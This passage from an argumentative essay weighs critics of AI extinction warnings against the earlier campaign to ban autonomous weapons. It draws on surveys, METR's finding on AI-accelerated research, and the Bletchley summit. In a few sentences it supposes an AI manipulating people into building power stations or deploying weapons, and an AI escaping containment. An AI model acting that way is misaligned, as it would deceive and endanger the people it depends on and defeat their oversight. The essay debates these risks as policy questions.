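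This is a good argument against the idea that cleverer species naturally wipe out less clever ones. It is less convincing as a survey of what an AI could do, since past extinctions did not involve anything that could communicate with its victims in language. Richards and colleagues recognise this and consider an AI that manipulates people into building power stations or deploying weapons for it. They reply that societies should train people to resist manipulation, much as they train them to spot phishing emails. That seems a limited defence against an AI assumed to be better than humans at almost everything.

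The checkpoints also work only if governments are willing to stop at them, which campaigners against autonomous weapons have particular reason to doubt. In 2016 governments agreed that the weapons did not exist yet, so the first use of one should have been an obvious checkpoint. In November 2026 Brazil told the Review Conference that the weapons were in use, and the conference responded by extending the drafting for two more years.

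Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, gives a different reply in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He thinks the fundamental danger is that artificial superintelligence would confer great power and make dangerous technologies easier to create. An AI that faithfully obeyed its user would still be dangerous if the user wanted to build a terrible weapon. He believes many people find a *rogue* superintelligence implausible and mistakenly dismiss existential risk altogether. Much of what Richards and colleagues say about an AI's dependence on people does not apply to the risk from an obedient AI, because its user supplies the motive.

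Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor of information technology at Gresham College in London, combined the two dangers in his comment for the Science Media Centre. He asked whether a large number of superintelligent aliens with internet access could devise a way to eliminate humans, for example by designing a series of deadly viruses and getting them made. He wrote that if nobody can prove this is impossible, it seems prudent to treat it as a threat to human existence.

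Thomas's standard is too low, because people can rarely prove that a disaster is impossible. Richards and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a tiny probability of it outweighs every other problem. They argue that probabilities have to matter, and that this is why governments spend relatively little on deflecting asteroids.

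But most people who worry about extinction do not think the probability is tiny. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from AI at about one in ten over the following century in *The Precipice* (2020). Anyone who accepts a figure near that can justify a large effort without appealing to infinite stakes. Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely" but don't give a number, so the main disagreement is over the probability, which neither side can check against past cases.

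A newer kind of scepticism makes fewer claims about what AI cannot do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this ends in superintelligence. Their view is easier to defend in 2026 than Sharkey's, because rapid progress does not refute it. It also leads them to call for institutional reform and to describe the resilience of society as the most neglected defence against AI risks, whereas governments in Geneva that doubted the weapons would arrive soon usually concluded that they could wait.

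### Whether there is any evidence

Sharkey's stronger claim was that there was no evidence of an existential threat. Whether he was right depends on what counts as evidence. Human extinction has never happened, and if only past cases count, no argument for preventing a first disaster can succeed. The campaign had faced this problem in 2013 and relied on other kinds of evidence, such as the direction of military research and the known limits of robots in telling civilians from soldiers.

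Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, made a more precise complaint, writing that the 2023 statement did not indicate "which specific scenario" could kill eight billion people. He thought that unemployment, misinformation and discrimination certainly would not, and that it was up to those who wrote the warning to explain what could. This is a fair criticism of a sentence that the signatories evidently kept short so that many people could agree on it.

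Researchers on catastrophic risks have described some scenarios in more detail, enough for a critic to dispute them. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who wrote at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, examine two that involve military AI. The first is the use of swarms of lethal autonomous weapons, and they also consider the barriers that might prevent it. The second is the use of AI in and around nuclear weapons, where they outline six ways it could make nuclear war more likely. Their subject is global catastrophe, a broader category than extinction, since a war could kill hundreds of millions without ending humanity.

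Some advocates have conceded that their evidence was thin. In a part of the podcast interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* headed "Speculative to Serious", the host reminds Ord that *The Precipice* described the case for existential risk from AI as "clearly speculative". Ord had therefore used the critics' own word for a risk that he put at one in ten. He thought a speculative argument could still justify action, as did everyone who wanted a ban on autonomous weapons while agreeing that none existed.

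In 2023, sceptics pointed to the weakness of the systems then available. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in The Wire Science that there was "no obvious path" from models that predict the next word to an AI that could form hostile intent or escape containment. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at the University of Leeds, noted that language models could not reliably construct complex plans. He expected artificial general intelligence eventually, but not soon.

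Cohn nevertheless said that the time to start planning for much more powerful systems was "certainly now", because international negotiations take so long. He agreed with the sceptics about existing technology but drew a different conclusion from it. Egypt and Mexico had taken the same position on autonomous weapons in 2016.

More evidence came in November 2026, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR examined internal data from the AI company Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

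That matters because many arguments for superintelligence depend on AI speeding up its own development. In 2023 Thomas said it seemed inevitable that people would use AI systems "to invent ways to develop AI capabilities further". This was still a forecast when Sharkey dismissed the threat, but three years later it had been measured.

Faster research is evidence for one early step in the argument, but it does not show that an AI would want to harm anyone, or that the AI could kill everyone if it did. Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If running a war or an economy is mostly open-ended work, progress on verifiable tasks may be weak evidence that AI could do it. Sharkey's claim that there was no evidence has become harder to defend since 2023, but whether the evidence is sufficient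 is still open to argument.

### Whether it diverts attention

Nearly all the critics say that extinction warnings distract people from other harms, and many of them seem to care about this more than about how likely extinction is. According to The Wire Science, Calo wrote that society can in theory deal with both, but that money and attention are finite. Richards and colleagues add that governments pass only so many laws a year, and that laws written for a superintelligence may not suit anything else. For instance, restricting the open release of AI models might help prevent an uncontrollable AI but also make it harder to prevent monopolies.

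Although attention is finite, paying attention to extinction doesn't necessarily leave less for biased policing, since it could equally draw attention from football or tax policy. A frightening warning might also bring new people to the whole subject. Richards and colleagues accept that talk of a rogue superintelligence could help draw policymakers to AI safety, though they worry that it may backfire.

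Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more whichever headlines they read. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim. But a minister who holds a summit on one subject has less time for another, a constraint that people reading headlines in a survey don't face.

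Bletchley is therefore a better case for the campaigners. According to PoliticsHome, Nolan and Maryam said no human rights groups were present and the few civil society guests had received late invitations. They feared that the new British AI Safety Institute would concentrate on long-term risks from the most advanced models at the expense of current ones. A week before the summit, Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws "for something we don't yet fully understand", according to Computer Weekly. The magazine also reports that he had put £100 million into a taskforce on AI safety.

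Seven years earlier, the Foreign Office minister Tobias Ellwood had told the campaign it was too soon to ban something nobody could define. Sunak was making much the same argument, even though he took the risk of extinction seriously enough to organise a summit about it. A government could evidently voice concern about extinction and still decline to write rules, so Amnesty had reason to be suspicious.

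Nolan and Maryam also pointed out a counterexample from the same week. The United States issued an executive order on AI that dealt with present concerns in housing, policing, health care and employment, and announced its own safety institute. American officials thus attended to both present harms and emerging risks, as some researchers on existential risk want governments to do. In The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk welcomed the summit's declaration but said that work on emerging risks "must not detract" from work on concrete harms such as bias and loss of privacy.

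Some people in this dispute class autonomous weapons as a present concern, and others class them with the speculative risks. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) warns that apocalyptic predictions could distract from immediate concerns, among which it includes "someday, killer robots". A commentator whom the University of Oxford quoted after Bletchley said, "I am not a 'doomer'. Killer robots are not top of my worry list", apparently treating killer robots as a doomer's concern. The passages of the open letter that Computer Weekly quotes list unfair dismissals, loan decisions, surveillance and predictive policing as harms of "the here and now", but not weapons. Putting present harms first could therefore easily have made the campaign's own subject a lower priority.

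Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, think that autonomous weapons had recently received little attention compared with superintelligence. Even if they are right, that does not show that concern about superintelligence drew attention away from the weapons. Support for a weapons treaty still grew quickly before the 2026 Review Conference, so extinction warnings did not prevent that growth, though they may have slowed or helped it.

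The Future of Life Institute is the strongest example of an organisation doing both kinds of work. Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) announced a letter that the institute had helped to organise. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented the letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. By then over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed it. The institute later made the film *Slaughterbots* with Russell. Its podcast *Banning nuclear autonomous weapons with Richard Moyes and Miriam Struyk* featured campaigners from Article 36 and the peace organisation PAX. Moyes had helped to found the campaign and coined the phrase "meaningful human control".

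In September 2026, two months before the Review Conference, the institute co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former world leaders. Ministers and UN officials at the forum called on states to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in November. The institute had by then worked on such weapons for eleven years, which makes it unlikely that it saw them as a distraction from extinction.

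One institute is too small a sample to show how a whole field spends its time, but other organisations also treat the two subjects as connected. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* describes AI-enabled warfare as an under-studied and under-funded problem that could make great power war and nuclear instability more likely. Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, so its recommendations can move money towards the subject. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025), which works on catastrophic risks, covers military AI in its annual report and notes that the UN expert group has produced no binding agreement.

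The public may not make the same connection. In a survey by Jungherr and colleagues, people who worried more about the dangers of AI were slightly more willing to accept military AI, so campaigners cannot assume that everyone frightened by extinction warnings will support a weapons treaty.

### Whether it serves AI companies

The groups behind the Bletchley letter pointed out that the companies building the most advanced systems were also trying to shape the rules for them. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, went further in the Science Media Centre's collection and called the companies' warnings a "distraction technique". She argued that describing AI itself as the danger makes it harder to hold people and organisations accountable.

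Calo explained how a company might benefit from warning about extinction. Correcting biased products or paying for environmental damage is expensive, and shareholders dislike it. Preventing extinction might require only "vague whitepapers", some workshops and donations to sympathetic computer science laboratories. A warning that AI could end humanity also advertises the technology's power and gives a government a reason to keep China from developing it first. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* similarly argues that the "loudest prophets of superintelligence" are the people building it.

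The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, a member of ICRAC according to her AI Now Institute profile (*Lucy Suchman*), has a related concern. In *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI*, Suchman (2023) argues that people have come to treat AI as a single thing, and that this encourages further investment in the techniques grouped under that name. Both enthusiasts and people who fear extinction speak of AI this way. But her argument is about the category and is not a charge against extinction warnings in particular.

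These accounts of who benefits may be correct, but the danger could still be real. The arms maker Kalashnikov had an obvious reason to exaggerate when it marketed weapons that could supposedly choose their own targets, yet its advertising was still a sign of where the industry was heading. No campaigner would have accepted that a danger was imaginary because a manufacturer boasted about it.

Calo himself thought most of the signatories were sincere, and hundreds came from outside the companies. Commercial interests can also favour scepticism. A company wanting to avoid restrictions on its most advanced models could quote Richards and colleagues, one of whom is a Google executive, on why extinction should not be a global priority. Neither his job nor Altman's makes the argument or the warning wrong.

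Some advocates also ask for more than Calo predicted. In February 2026, after a dispute between an AI company and the US Department of War, Tegmark argued that people's protection should not depend on a company's own rules. He called on lawmakers to put the limits into law.

Amnesty's complaint about the guest list at Bletchley still holds despite all these replies, because it does not depend on whether extinction is likely. If AI could kill everyone, it would be even worse for the companies building it to dominate the meeting about it.

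### Whether campaigners can make the charge consistently

Sharkey's phrase about risks that "don't yet exist or might never exist" closely resembles Britain's 2017 position that lethal autonomous weapons "do not, and may never, exist". The two arguments are also similar in other ways.

| Point | Governments against a weapons ban, 2014 to 2019 | Critics of extinction warnings, mostly 2023 | Main difference |
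|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The weapons did not exist and perhaps never would | No AI can end humanity, and perhaps none ever will | Hardly any |
| Precursors | Highly automated weapons were a separate matter | Models that predict words do not lead to a hostile AI | The weapons already in service could find targets by themselves, while METR's evidence for AI concerns research |
| Definability | States had no agreed definition | Advocates had not said how extinction would happen | A weapon is easier to describe than every possible route to extinction |
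| Victims | Nobody could give valid examples of harm | The victims who matter now are people whom existing AI harms | The critics want to help other victims |
| Cost of waiting | Low, since existing law was enough | Low, since checkpoints would give a warning | Nobody could write a better rule after an extinction |

The difference over victims also affected what each side wanted done. Governments that denied that the weapons existed usually concluded that no new rules were needed. Amnesty wanted binding rules on AI at once, but for different harms. It was arguing about priorities, and ranking one danger above another doesn't require the reasoning of a government that wanted to do nothing.

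Campaigners can also defend themselves by pointing to what they knew when they asked for a ban. Prototypes and similar weapons already existed. The Harpy, which attacks radars, had been searching for its own targets since the 1990s, and a version that attacked people would have needed no great scientific discovery. States could draft a treaty requiring meaningful human control over the choice of a target. The expected harm was also familiar, because a machine that cannot tell a farmer from a fighter kills in much the same way as a landmine, and doctors had treated landmine victims for decades.

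On this defence, the trouble with extinction warnings is that they depend on many further things going wrong, and little is known about each of them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues made this comparison when they wrote that the danger from autonomous weapons "requires fewer assumptions about the course of technological development". Buolamwini's objection to a "hyperbolic jump" is similar. A campaigner can hold this view and still support action against some weapons that nobody has built.

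An advocate of extinction warnings can reply that the campaign also asked for action in advance. Campaigners argued for acting before armies came to depend on the technology. This argument is one half of Collingridge's dilemma, and it applies equally to companies and governments that come to depend on advanced AI.

The advocate can also match parts of the defence. METR's assessment describes a precursor, though a less direct one than the Harpy. Some rules are easy to draft, and Richards and colleagues suggest one themselves when they say that everyone can probably agree to keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. Some of the harms are familiar too. Oscar Mendez Maldonado, a lecturer in robotics at the University of Surrey, mentioned software for discovering medicines that people had turned to developing chemical weapons. (He took this as a reason to worry more about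 human misuse than about an AI takeover. For Nielsen, making such technologies easier to create is part of the existential risk.)

Buolamwini's contrast depends on whether the warnings require sentient machines. Some people who give these warnings may imagine such machines, but Nielsen's argument does not require a machine to have feelings or wishes. Sharkey had to make a similar correction for the campaign in 2013, explaining that killer robots were not "self-willed" Terminators. Advocates of extinction warnings can fairly complain that Nolan and Maryam used the film to stand for their whole argument, as newspapers had done with the campaign's.

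How inconsistent each campaigner is therefore depends on what they said. Asaro's decision to leave Skynet out of the campaign doesn't commit him to any view about extinction. Buolamwini's objection is consistent with supporting a pre-emptive ban, even if it addresses only one version of the warning. Amnesty's complaint about who attended Bletchley is sound, and so is its demand for rules on existing systems. The problem is the letter's use of the words "speculation" and "remote". In 2014 Amnesty wanted a ban on weapons that it agreed did not exist, so it can't dismiss a danger just because it lies in the future. It would have to explain why this forecast is worse than its own was.

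Sharkey could give an explanation of that kind. He objected early on that autonomous robots could not tell combatants from civilians, and he might say that nobody has given him an equally specific reason to fear extinction. That would be consistent, though he would now have to deal with Nielsen's argument and METR's findings. But he also objected to risks that do not yet exist or might never exist, and this would have been just as good an objection to his own campaign. In 2016 he answered the claim that the weapons did not exist by saying that it hid how openly states were rushing to develop them. People who warn of extinction could now say much the same to him about AI companies.
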